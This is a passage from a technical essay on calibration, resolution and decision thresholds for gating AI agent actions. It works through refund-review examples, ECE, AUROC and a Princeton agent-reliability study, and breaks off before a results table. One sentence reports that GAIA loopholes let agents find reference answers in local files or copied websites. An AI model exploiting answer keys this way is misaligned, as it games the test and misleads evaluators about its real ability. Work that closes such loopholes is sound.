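*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof. The forecaster may use only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. The proof first assumes that Nature must announce its strategy, including any coin flips it will use. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain on each day and round it to the nearest permitted value, which keeps the expected miscalibration below about 1/k over a long enough period. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy Nature might announce. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then guarantees a single randomised strategy that does equally well when Nature announces nothing. A large enough k makes the remaining error as small as one likes.

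A long record of calibration therefore doesn't prove expertise. Foster and Vohra also report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that extends the problem to other tests. If a test ends after a finite number of days and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would almost certainly pass it, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass it with the same probability.

If it rains on every odd day and never on an even one, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who has noticed the pattern gets a perfect score of 0. Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration. They also show how to improve an expert's miscalibrated forecasts without losing the expertise in them. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast lowers the Brier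 score in the long run by at least the original miscalibration. The new forecasts may still be miscalibrated, but a second, randomised procedure achieves the same reduction and also guarantees calibration.

Foster and Vohra's method requires the outcome of each forecast before making the next, so a language model that gets no such feedback can't use it. If that model's probabilities turn out to be calibrated on new cases, they must reflect at least the base rate. The theorem is more relevant to a service that keeps adjusting its probabilities to a customer's results, because such a service can reach good calibration without distinguishing between any two cases.

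Calibration is still useful to whoever acts on the probability. Foster and Hart prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a decision-maker who takes calibrated forecasts at face value has no regret in the long run, meaning that no fixed rule for reinterpreting the forecasts would have led to better decisions. This holds for any bounded gains and losses.

### Calibration within groups

An example from Foster and Vohra suggests a stricter test. Suppose the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over all days, and also over the odd days and the even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so the forecast would fail a check on just those days. Even a forecaster who started out knowing nothing would have to learn the pattern to pass this check.

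Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, generalize the idea into a requirement called multicalibration. An estimator is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated within each group. The groups may overlap, and there may be very many, such as all the groups that four yes-or-no attributes can pick out. But a case's own data must be enough to tell whether it belongs to a group.

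The constant fails this test wherever the groups differ. Suppose B's split of the refund requests corresponds to something visible: 800 customers attached a receipt, and the agent decided 99% of their requests correctly, while the other 200 attached none and the figure was 54%. Estimator A's 0.90 is then too low in the first group and far too high in the second. An estimator that is calibrated in both groups must also have resolution, because of a short argument about averages:

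```
average of p within group g  =  event frequency in group g
resolution  =  variance of p  ≥  variance of the group frequencies  =  0.0324
```

The first line follows from calibration within the group. The second holds because numbers vary at least as much as their group averages do. Calibration within groups therefore guarantees at least as much resolution as the groups provide.

The guarantee does not cover differences within a group, since an estimator can be calibrated for the group by giving every member the group's average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues discuss a lender who does this to a poor community, so that the members who would repay a loan are refused along with the rest. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates the equivalent for language models, using 100,000 questions with ten answers each. One of its estimators uses the difficulty of each question but ignores the answers.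 This estimator is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.17, compared with 0.25 for a single constant probability. It would help an agent decide which questions to pass to a person, but it can't help the agent choose among the ten answers to a question, because all ten get the same probability.

Finer groups also require more data. Höltgen notes that calibration becomes harder to achieve as predictions become more informative. One reason is that each probability is then based on fewer cases. The number of labelled cases that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows much faster as the groups get smaller or the permitted error shrinks. In the simplest version of their bound, which they go on to improve, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of cases by 64. They also prove that one can make any estimator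 multicalibrated without making it less accurate, as measured by its squared distance from the true probabilities.

Calibration can be much worse within a group than overall. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, sorted requests by topic. For one multilingual model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.045 across all Portuguese requests but 0.312 for those about dates and times. Part of that difference is an artefact, since this measure tends to be too high in small groups.

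### When the outcome cannot be predicted

Giving nearly the same probability every time isn't always a fault in a forecaster. Foster and Hart note that if rain is as random as a fair coin toss, the right forecast is 50% every day, and no forecaster can get a Brier score below 0.25 in the long run. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a similar example with two cities. A forecast made a year ahead gives each of ten winter days a 0.8 chance of rain in city A and a 0.2 chance in city B, and it then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of city A complains that its sunny days deserved the same forecast as B's because they were just as sunny, but nobody could have known a year ahead which days those would be.

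*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits the score in a way that separates a lazy constant from a justified one. Let t be the best probability that anyone could give using everything the agent can see. Then:

```
Brier score  =  average (p − q)²   +   average (q − t)²    +   average t(1 − t)
                miscalibration         information lost        unpredictable remainder
```

Recalibration can remove the first term, but only a better estimator can reduce the second. The third stays the same unless the agent sees more information. If B's numbers are the best possible for the refund requests, A's score of 0.09 consists of 0.0324 in lost information and 0.0576 that no estimator could avoid. Lin and colleagues draw a related distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. They add that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from unreliable tools and changing surroundings,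 and that a model can't estimate this part by examining itself.

What counts as unpredictable depends on what the agent can see. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 40 out of 1,000 refund requests come from account thieves, and that their messages are identical to those of real customers. The right probability that a request is genuine is then 0.96 for every message. An estimator that sees only the messages would do worse than this constant if it varied its numbers, as C did. Now suppose the agent can also see login records, that 50 requests came from a new device, and that thieves sent 35 of those. The right probability falls to 0.30 for these 50 requests and rises to about 0.995 for the other 950, so the login records remove about 60% of the uncertainty.

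In practice, nobody knows t, so a developer who gets nearly the same number for every case can't tell whether the estimator is ignoring useful information or the event is unpredictable. The developer can look for a visible feature, such as a missing receipt, that splits the cases into groups with clearly different outcomes. If one exists, the estimator has missed useful information. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warn that a group picked out after the results are known may differ only by chance, so the difference has to appear in new cases too. If a thorough search finds no such feature, the constant estimate may well be right, and the developer will probably gain more by giving the agent new information than by asking a better model the same question.

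## When does a probability make a branch worth having?

Suppose a wrong decision on a refund request costs the shop $100, while a review by an employee costs $5 and always finds the right answer. The shop can then calculate its threshold. If the agent's decision is right with probability p:

```
expected cost of acting  =  (1 − p) × 100
cost of a review         =  5
acting is cheaper if (1 − p) × 100 < 5, that is, if p > 0.95
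```

If a wrong action costs L and a review costs e, the threshold is 1 − e/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold alone has the lowest expected cost, provided the probabilities are calibrated. Its uniqueness assumes that some cases have probabilities close to the threshold. If an estimator returns only 0.99 and 0.54, every threshold between them leads to the same decisions.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a review still costs $5, the threshold falls to 0.75 when a mistake costs $20 and rises to 0.999 when a mistake costs $5,000.

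Reviewers also miss errors. If a review corrects only a share c of the wrong decisions, it saves c × (1 − p) × L on average, and the threshold becomes 1 − e/(cL). The hurried reviewer in the earlier example approved half of the wrong decisions, so c is 0.5 and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about whole runs. They argue that a run's probability of failure matters less for a decision than the intervention advantage, which is how much the outcome depends on what the agent does now.

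### What the information is worth

The shop would lose $10,000 on the 100 wrong decisions if it acted on all 1,000 proposals, whereas reviewing them all would cost $5,000. Without probabilities, its best option is therefore to review everything.

Estimator A returns 0.90 for every request, which is below the 0.95 threshold, so the gate also sends everything to review and the cost is still $5,000. Estimator B returns 0.99 for 800 requests and 0.54 for the other 200. The gate acts on the 800, of which 8 are wrong, and sends the 200 to review. The errors cost $800 and the reviews cost $1,000, for a total of $1,800.

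The $3,200 difference is the value of the information in B's numbers, which is the shop's lowest achievable cost without them minus its lowest achievable cost with them. All of it comes from the 800 requests that the shop no longer sends to the employee, where an average loss of $1 replaces a $5 review. The other 200 go to the employee either way. A number that is the same for every request always has a value of zero, because it leads to the same action every time and the shop could have chosen that action without it.

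By the same calculation, the shop should pay at most $3.20 per request for B. A perfect estimator would send only the 100 wrong decisions to review, for $500, and be worth $4,500. B provides 71% of that value, although it removes only 36% of the uncertainty in the Brier score.

The value depends heavily on the costs:

| Cost of a review | Threshold | Lowest cost without information | Cost with B | Value of B's information |
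|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.995 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| $5 | 0.95 | $5,000 | $1,800 | $3,200 |
| $10 | 0.90 | $10,000 | $2,800 | $7,200 |
| $20 | 0.80 | $10,000 | $4,800 | $5,200 |
| $50 | 0.50 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

B's numbers, and therefore their resolution, are the same in every row. When a review costs 50 cents, it's worth reviewing even the requests with a probability of 0.99, because a 1% chance of losing $100 loses $1 on average. When a review costs $50, it's cheaper to act even on the doubtful requests, which lose $46 on average. In both cases all of B's numbers fall on the same side of the threshold, so the shop may as well remove the branch. The value is highest at $10, where the threshold equals the base rate. At that price, a shop without information loses the same amount whether it acts on everything or reviews everything, so it has the most to gain from telling the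 requests apart.

### A tuned cut-off or a calibrated probability?

B's calibration matters because the gate compares each probability with a threshold. Suppose estimator F returns 0.90 wherever B returns 0.99, and 0.50 wherever B returns 0.54. F ranks the requests exactly as B does, but its probabilities are too low. With the threshold at 0.95, the gate sends every request to review, which costs $5,000, the same as with an estimator that can't distinguish between requests.

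The shop can fix this without correcting F's numbers. It can use past requests with known outcomes to calculate the total cost at each possible cut-off, then pick the cheapest. Any cut-off between F's two numbers, such as 0.70, sends the right 200 requests to review and brings the cost back to $1,800.

If the cost of a review rises to $50, B's user recalculates the threshold as 0.50 and acts on every request, which costs $10,000. F's user, with the old cut-off of 0.70, still reviews 200 requests and pays $800 + $10,000 = $10,800, which is more than the shop would pay with no gate.

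If the shop has kept its labelled requests, F's user can tune the cut-off again in seconds. But this effectively recalibrates F, because it uses labels that show how often decisions with each score were right. The tuned cut-off preserves only part of that information, namely which scores fall on each side of one threshold.

That part is no longer enough when the stakes differ between requests. With a review at $5, a decision with a probability of 0.99 should go ahead if a mistake costs $20, but not if it costs $5,000. F's user needs a separate cut-off for each amount and enough labelled requests to tune it, whereas B's user only needs the formula. (B must then be calibrated among the large refunds too, as the example with ten $5,000 payments showed.)

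More exits also mean more cut-offs. Suppose the shop can have a stronger model check a decision for $1, and this check corrects half of the mistakes. It then has three options:

```
act:                       100 × (1 − p)
check by stronger model:   1 + 50 × (1 − p)
review by employee:        5
```

Acting is cheapest when the probability is above 0.98, using the stronger model is cheapest between 0.92 and 0.98, and asking the employee is cheapest below 0.92. Someone with calibrated probabilities can calculate both thresholds from the costs.

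A good ranking is also not enough when the software multiplies probabilities by amounts of money. Suppose an employee has time to review one more request. For the first request, F returns 0.90 and a mistake would cost $1,000. For the second, F returns 0.50 and a mistake would cost $100. F's probabilities give expected losses of $100 and $50, so the employee reviews the first request. But the true probabilities are 0.99 and 0.54, so the expected losses are $10 and $46, and the employee should have reviewed the second. Totals calculated from F's probabilities are wrong too. They give a loss of $8,000 for the 800 automatic decisions, when the actual loss is $800.

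A tuned score is therefore good enough for a single branch with fixed costs, a stable mix of cases and labelled examples to tune on. Many branches meet these conditions, so their owners needn't worry much about calibration. Calibration becomes useful when costs change or differ between cases, when several branches use the same score, or when the software adds up expected values.

### Taking a calibrated number at face value

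B's user treated 0.99 as if it were the true probability of each decision being right, although some of those decisions were certainly wrong. This was justified because acting as if a calibrated number were the true probability is the best policy among those that use only that number. Gopalan and Hu (2025) prove this in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, and Simeone (2026) gives a similar proof in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*.

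The proof looks at one group of cases at a time. Take all the cases with the stated probability p, and let q be the share of them in which the event happens. A policy that sees only the number can't tell these cases apart, so it has to treat them all alike. If it chooses action a, the average cost is:

```
q × cost(a, event happens)  +  (1 − q) × cost(a, event does not happen)
```

A user who trusts the probability p calculates the same sum with p in place of q and picks the action that makes it smallest. If p is calibrated, it equals q, so this action also minimizes the group's actual loss. The same is true of every other group, so the user minimizes the total loss.

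Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse: if treating the numbers as true probabilities is the best policy in every decision problem, the numbers must be calibrated. One problem is enough to show this. Suppose the user must name a number between 0 and 1 and is penalized by its squared distance from the outcome. If the event happens in a fraction q of the cases where the model gives probability p, the best number to name in those cases is q. A user who names p instead incurs an extra penalty of (p − q)² per case on average. Averaged over all cases, this extra penalty is the miscalibration term of the Brier score.

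Because p = q, users can also calculate the expected loss from their decisions before they see any outcomes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, consider this as important as choosing the right action, because outcomes often arrive late or never. A hospital, for example, may never learn what happened to some of its patients.

This result assumes that the user has "only that number." It holds for A as well: if 0.90 is all the shop has, reviewing everything is the best policy. Simeone notes that acting through an uninformative predictor can lead to large losses, because the action can't adapt to the case. A user with other information may do better than the result suggests, as with DeGroot's two experts. But combining forecasts is difficult because, according to *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026), calibration alone doesn't determine what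 a given combination means.

The result also assumes that the user cares about average costs. Simeone contrasts this with a risk-averse user, who wants the best outcome that can be guaranteed with, say, 95% probability. At the refund gate, this user can count on losing nothing by acting if p is at least 0.95. Below that, the user has to allow for a $100 loss and prefers the $5 review. The threshold is 0.95 whatever the two amounts are, as long as a review costs less than a mistake. A firm that sets a required accuracy instead of weighing costs does something similar. Simeone points out that such a guarantee limits how often things go wrong but not how badly.

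### When one estimator is better for everyone

According to the previous section, anyone choosing between two calibrated experts should prefer the more refined one, whatever the decision. This follows from the result about face value. Since B is more refined than A, a user of B could add noise to B's numbers to imitate A's, then act on them as A's user would. The imitated numbers are calibrated and occur as often as A's, so both users would have the same average loss. But no policy based only on B's numbers and random noise can beat taking B's numbers at face value. Someone who takes B's numbers at face value therefore does at least as well as A's user, whatever the losses and however many actions are possible.

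The statistician David Blackwell proved the reverse in the early 1950s. If one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, then adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. DeGroot and Fienberg's refinement is this ordering, called the Blackwell order, applied to calibrated forecasters.

To check how an estimator for a yes-or-no event performs across all possible decisions, it is enough to check it at every threshold. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows why. When a user trusts a forecast and acts on it, their loss depends on the forecast and the outcome, and this loss is always a proper scoring rule. Any bounded proper scoring rule is, in effect, a weighted sum of simple ones, each of which corresponds to a choice between two actions at a single threshold. So if one estimator's loss is no higher than another's at every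 threshold, it is no higher in any decision.

By this test B beats A, since the last column of the table above would not be negative at any review cost. E returned 1.00 for 500 requests, all decided correctly, and 0.80 for the other 500, of which 400 were decided correctly. B and E can't be ranked, because a gate using E costs less if a review costs under about $2.67, and a gate using B costs less from there up to $46. Above $46 they cost the same.

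When two estimators can't be ranked, someone who doesn't yet know the costs still needs a way to choose between them. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines the informativeness gap as the largest advantage that one estimator's users can have over the other's in any decision problem with limited stakes. At the refund gate, E's largest advantage over B is $500 per thousand requests, when a review costs $1, while B's largest advantage over E is $5,200, when a review costs $20. A provider that doesn't know its customers' costs would therefore have good reason to choose B. The measure also works for miscalibrated estimators, which the Blackwell order can't compare.

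### Chow's rule and decision calibration

Full calibration covers every possible user, which is more than most gates need, and verifying it takes far too much data when there are many options. Several weaker requirements cover only some users or guarantee them less.

The oldest decision rule of this kind is for a machine that may answer or decline to answer. C. K. Chow worked it out in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters, and Lin and colleagues cite Chow's 1970 paper on it among the foundations of uncertainty estimation. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and t for declining, the machine should give its most probable answer when that answer's probability is at least 1 − t, and decline otherwise. The shop's threshold is the same rule with t = e/L. Chow's rule doesn't use the probabilities of the other answers, because every wrong answer has the same penalty and so a less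 probable answer is never a better choice.

Chow's rule uses only the top probability, so one might expect confidence calibration, which concerns only that probability, to be sufficient. Zhao and colleagues make this precise. They call a predictor decision-calibrated for a family of decision problems if its users can correctly compute, from the predictions alone, the average loss of every decision rule that is optimal for some problem in the family. Such users know their average loss in advance and can't reduce it by switching to a rule that is optimal for another problem in the family. They prove that a predictor has confidence calibration exactly when it is decision-calibrated for all answer-or-reject problems. Classwise calibration corresponds to a family of problems about one class at a time, and calibration of the whole list of probabilities corresponds to the family of all decision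 problems.

The guarantee covers only the rules in the family. In the earlier table of 30 refund requests, a user of Chow's rule would correctly expect to be wrong in 60% of the answered cases. But they would not learn that paying was the better choice in the first ten requests, because no rule in the family gives the second-best answer. This family is the wrong choice when some mistakes do much more harm than others, as they do for a self-driving car.

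Decision calibration is useful because it doesn't require exponentially many labelled cases. If each user chooses among at most a fixed number of actions, the number of cases that Zhao and colleagues' correction algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the number of classes and actions. In tests on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the algorithm led to better decisions than existing correction methods did.

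### No worse than the base rate

Another, weaker guarantee is that trusting the forecasts leaves no user worse off than using the base rate. A good Brier score does not ensure even this. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster always announces 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of a constant 50%. Suppose a user has to bet every day for 1,000 days. A bet on rain wins $9 or loses $1, while a bet on a dry day wins $1 or loses $9.

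| Policy | Bets on rain | Bets on a dry day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the forecaster | 400 won, 100 lost: +$3,500 | 400 won, 100 lost: −$500 | $3,000 |
| Trust a constant 50% | 500 won, 500 lost: +$4,000 | none | $4,000 |

At these odds, betting on rain is right whenever its probability is above 10%. It rains on 20% of the days when the forecaster announces 0%, so the user should still bet on rain on those days, but can't tell this from the forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any single bounded scoring rule, including the Brier score, some forecaster scores as well as always forecasting the base rate but leaves some user clearly worse off.

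They therefore define the U-calibration error as the most that any user with bounded stakes can lose by trusting the forecasts instead of the base rate. It is never more than a small multiple of the ordinary calibration error, so good calibration limits the loss for all such users. A low U-calibration error doesn't guarantee good calibration, however. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 25% chance of rain on days that all turn out dry and 75% on days that all turn out rainy. These forecasts are badly miscalibrated, but no user would be better off with a constant 50%.

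U-calibration is also easier to achieve than ordinary calibration for a forecaster who learns the outcomes day by day and may face an adversary. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method whose total U-calibration error over T days grows no faster than the square root of T. According to Gopalan and Hu, ordinary calibration error must grow at least as fast as T to the power 0.54389 in the worst case. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) suggests that, with such results, a single prediction service could spare each customer from running their own learning algorithm. But low U-calibration error is a modest guarantee, because a forecaster who always announces the base rate has zero U-calibration error.

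An estimator can rank decisions perfectly and still lead to higher costs than a constant probability. Estimator D returned 0.60 for every right decision and 0.40 for every wrong one. A shop that pays $20 per review and relies on D would review every decision, at a total cost of $20,000. With a constant 0.90, the shop would act on every decision without review, at a total cost of $10,000.

### Miscalibration in dollars

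Hu and Wu compare an estimator with a corrected version of itself instead of the base rate. For a given decision, they measure how much a user would gain if someone replaced each stated probability with the actual frequency. Their calibration decision loss is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. For the refund gate with $5 reviews, the loss can be read next to the value of information:

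| Estimator | Cost if the shop trusts it | Lowest cost possible with its numbers | Value of its information | Loss from miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.90 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| B: 0.99 or 0.54 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $3,200 | $0 |
| C: B's numbers at random | $9,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| D: 0.60 if right, 0.40 if wrong | $5,000 | $500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| F: 0.90 or 0.50 | $5,000 | $1,800 | $3,200 | $3,200 |

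In every row, the cost of trusting the estimator is $5,000, minus the value of its information, plus the loss from miscalibration. A formula in Gopalan and Hu's survey implies that the same breakdown applies to any decision problem. Murphy's split of the Brier score is the special case in which the user's loss is the squared error, so resolution is the value of the information. A, D and F cost the same here, but recalibration would save the shop $4,500 with D, $3,200 with F and nothing with A.

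The loss depends on both the decision and the estimator. F's probabilities are off by 0.08 on average, and with $5 reviews these errors cost the shop $3,200. With $20 reviews, the threshold is 0.80 and both of F's probabilities are on the correct side of it, so the same errors cost nothing. Hu and Wu conclude that the usual measure of miscalibration, the average gap between stated probability and frequency, often overstates the harm. They prove that the calibration decision loss is at most twice this gap and at least its square.

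Two examples from Gopalan and Hu show why the range is so wide. In both, the stated probabilities are off by the same amount, say 0.05. Suppose first that an estimator always returns 0.50 for an event that happens 55% of the time, and a user guesses "yes" only if the probability is above 0.50. The user always guesses "no" and is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, a loss of 0.10 per decision. Now suppose the stated probabilities are spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, and each is 0.05 too high. Whatever the threshold, the error changes the action only when the stated probability is just above it. The two actions are almost equally good in those few cases, so the loss is less than 0.003 per decision.

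DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a larger constant bias does more harm at the refund gate, because estimates that are all 0.03 too high have the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.92. The amount of added harm depends on how many cases lie between those two thresholds. The gate's owner should therefore count the cases with estimates near the threshold before paying for better calibration.

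## How are the two properties measured, and how do current agents score?

To evaluate a gate's probabilities, a developer needs past cases with known outcomes. Several standard measures summarize such cases, but each misses a kind of failure that matters for a gate.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram turns a table like Hallenbeck's rain forecasts into a graph. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability, the vertical axis shows how often the event happened, and each point stands for a group of cases with similar stated probabilities. If an estimator is calibrated, all its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. Estimator B, which returned 0.99 for 800 refund requests and 0.54 for the other 200, has two points on the diagonal. Estimator F returned 0.90 and 0.50 for the same two groups, so both its points lie above the diagonal.

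The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The developer sorts the cases into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps:

```
ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × | event frequency in bin − mean stated probability in bin |
```

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.08 for F. It is 0 for estimator A, which returned 0.90 for every request, and also 0 for B. ECE therefore doesn't distinguish B, which saved the shop $3,200, from A, which saved it nothing.

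The ECE also depends on how the decisions are binned. Estimator C assigned B's probabilities to decisions at random. If all the decisions go into a single bin, the mean stated probability is 0.90 and 90% of the decisions are right, so the ECE is 0. With ten bins of equal width, a common choice, the ECE is 0.144.

Even ten bins are too coarse for a gate with a threshold of 0.95, because all probabilities from 0.90 to 1 fall into the same bin. Suppose an estimator returns 0.91 for 500 decisions, of which 99% are right, and 0.99 for another 500, of which 91% are right. The bin's mean stated probability is 0.95 and 95% of its decisions are right, so the ECE is 0, but the gate would accept only the 500 decisions that are right less often.

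Narrow bins, by contrast, can make ECE too high. With few cases in a bin, the event frequency differs from the stated probability by chance, and because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these differences add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated estimator spreads 130 cases evenly over ten bins, its ECE will be about 0.09 on average. Two ECEs are comparable only if they come from the same bins and a similar number of cases.

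### AUROC, skill scores and risk-coverage curves

AUROC compares every right decision with every wrong one, counting ties as half. The refund requests give 900 × 100 = 90,000 such pairs. With A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. With B, the right decision has the higher number in 72,864 pairs and ties in 16,272, so the AUROC is (72,864 + 16,272 / 2) / 90,000 = 0.90.

AUROC uses only the order of the numbers, so F also gets 0.90 despite its miscalibration. AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate. B gave its high number to 88% of the right decisions and 8% of the wrong ones. If the agent got only 500 of 1,000 decisions right, the same percentages would put 440 right and 40 wrong decisions in the high group. The AUROC would still be 0.90, but 8.3% of the accepted decisions would be wrong instead of 1%.

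The Brier skill score takes the base rate into account. It is the share by which an estimator improves on the Brier score of a constant prediction equal to the base rate b:

```
skill = 1 − Brier score / (b(1 − b)) = (resolution − miscalibration) / uncertainty
```

A scores 0 and B scores 0.36. A negative score means that the constant would have been better. Because the skill score is resolution minus miscalibration, it can't show whether a low score comes from low resolution or high miscalibration. For example, an estimator G that returns 0.70 for every right decision and 0.30 for every wrong one has a Brier score of 0.3² = 0.09, the same as A's, so its skill is also 0. Recalibration would make G perfect but wouldn't improve A, which has no resolution.

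A risk-coverage curve comes closest to what the owner of a gate wants to know. The developer sorts the cases from the highest number to the lowest, then works out the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Coverage is the share of cases that the agent handles itself, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. Here it is for three of the estimators, including E, which returned 1.00 for 500 requests and 0.80 for the rest:

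| Share handled by the agent | Errors with A | Errors with B | Errors with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 1% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A's curve is flat. The curves of B and E cross, so a firm that tolerates no errors should prefer E, while one that wants to automate 80% of its requests should prefer B. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology*, from a Princeton University group that tests agents, condenses the curve into a score that is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The score makes it easy to compare many agents, but it doesn't show where curves cross. The curve also uses only the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a threshold of 0.95 gives 95% accuracy.

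| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Brier skill score | Errors at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 10% |
| B: 0.99 or 0.54 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 1% |
| C: B's numbers at random | 0.144 | 0.50 | −0.36 | 10% |
| D: 0.60 if right, 0.40 if wrong | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.78 | 0% |
| F: 0.90 or 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 1% |
| G: 0.70 if right, 0.30 if wrong | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

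Every column contains a tie between estimators that a gate should treat very differently. ECE and AUROC together separate A from B, and B from F. The base rate is still necessary, because an AUROC of 0.90 can occur with an error rate of 1% or 8%. Similarly, a Brier score of 0.09 is no better than a constant guess when 90% of the decisions are right, but excellent when half of them are.

### How many labelled cases does a gate need?

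To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the decisions its gate lets through are wrong, a firm needs to check about 300 of them and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n decisions would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. In general, the required number is roughly 3 divided by the permitted error rate, so a limit of 5% takes about 60 cases and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the firm finds one error, it needs 473 cases instead of 299 to support the 1% limit, and if it finds two, it needs 628.

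The gate's true error rate must be well below the limit for the gate to pass this check reliably. If the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors.

The calculation assumes 300 separate cases that the gate accepts. Running the same 30 tasks ten times each doesn't count, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. The firm also can't reuse the cases on which it tuned the cut-off. It chose the cut-off because errors on those cases were low, so the error rate on new cases will usually be higher.

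A low overall error rate doesn't show that the threshold is in the right place. Suppose the refund gate accepts 1,000 decisions. In 900 of them, the stated probability is at least 0.99, and 2 are wrong. In the other 100, it is between 0.95 and 0.97, and 20 are wrong. The overall error rate is only 2.2%, but those 20 mistakes cost $2,000, and an employee could have reviewed all 100 requests in that group for $500.

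The firm would need to label 3,000 random accepted cases to get 300 from that band, but it knows each case's score before labeling, so it can pick cases from the band directly. It then has to weight them before computing an ECE for all cases, because they are no longer a representative sample. If about 95% of the decisions in the band are right, 100 labels measure that share to within about 4 percentage points and 400 labels to within about 2. A hundred labels are easily enough to detect that decisions with a stated probability of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, but not enough to detect that the true figure is 93%. Missing the smaller error hardly matters, because acting then costs an average of $7 per request, compared with $5 for a review.

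AUROC is also hard to measure with few cases, and the main limit is the number of cases with the rarer outcome. A test with 1,000 successes and 10 failures provides little evidence of how well an agent's confidence distinguishes failures from successes.

### The Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, where it talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

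After each run, Rabanser and colleagues gave the agent its full conversation history and asked it to rate its confidence in its answer or solution from 0 to 100. The prompt listed things to consider, such as errors during the run and ambiguities in the task. It also described score ranges in words, for example "good confidence, minor doubts" for 61 to 80. The researchers chose this method because ordinary customers of the big providers can't see a model's internal numbers, and training a separate predictor requires labelled data.

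The rating thus applies to the success of the whole run and is given after the last step. On τ-bench, the agent has already changed the booking by then, so a gate could use the rating to call for a check but not to prevent a mistake. The prompt also doesn't define a rating of 80 as success in 80 out of 100 such runs, so some of the measured miscalibration may come from the prompt's wording rather than the model.

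The study reports calibration as 1 minus the ECE, so higher is better, and the group's dashboard uses ten bins of equal width. The study reports discrimination as AUROC. The overall score for what Rabanser and colleagues call predictability is 1 minus the Brier score.

They conclude that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, with Anthropic's Claude models ahead of the others. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it has become worse. They attribute this pattern to models becoming better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which tasks they will fail.

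The dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still lists these 15 agents as of 25 November 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since June. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the agents' calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93 and their AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.75. The same agent scores highest on both measures and is right in 74.6% of runs.

The final version of the study also closed some loopholes in GAIA that had let agents find the reference answers in a file on their own machine or on websites that host copies of the test. Faulty answer keys can also distort the scores, because an agent that solves a task correctly and says so looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study uses only the other 26. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google,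 Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability score is 0.56 on all 50 tasks and 0.78 on those 26, so excluding the faulty tasks halves its Brier score from 0.44 to 0.22.

### Did confidence move towards accuracy?

Separate results for each benchmark let us test the explanation. The GAIA figures below come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* table, and the τ-bench figures come from its reports on single models, such as *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and the Brier score.

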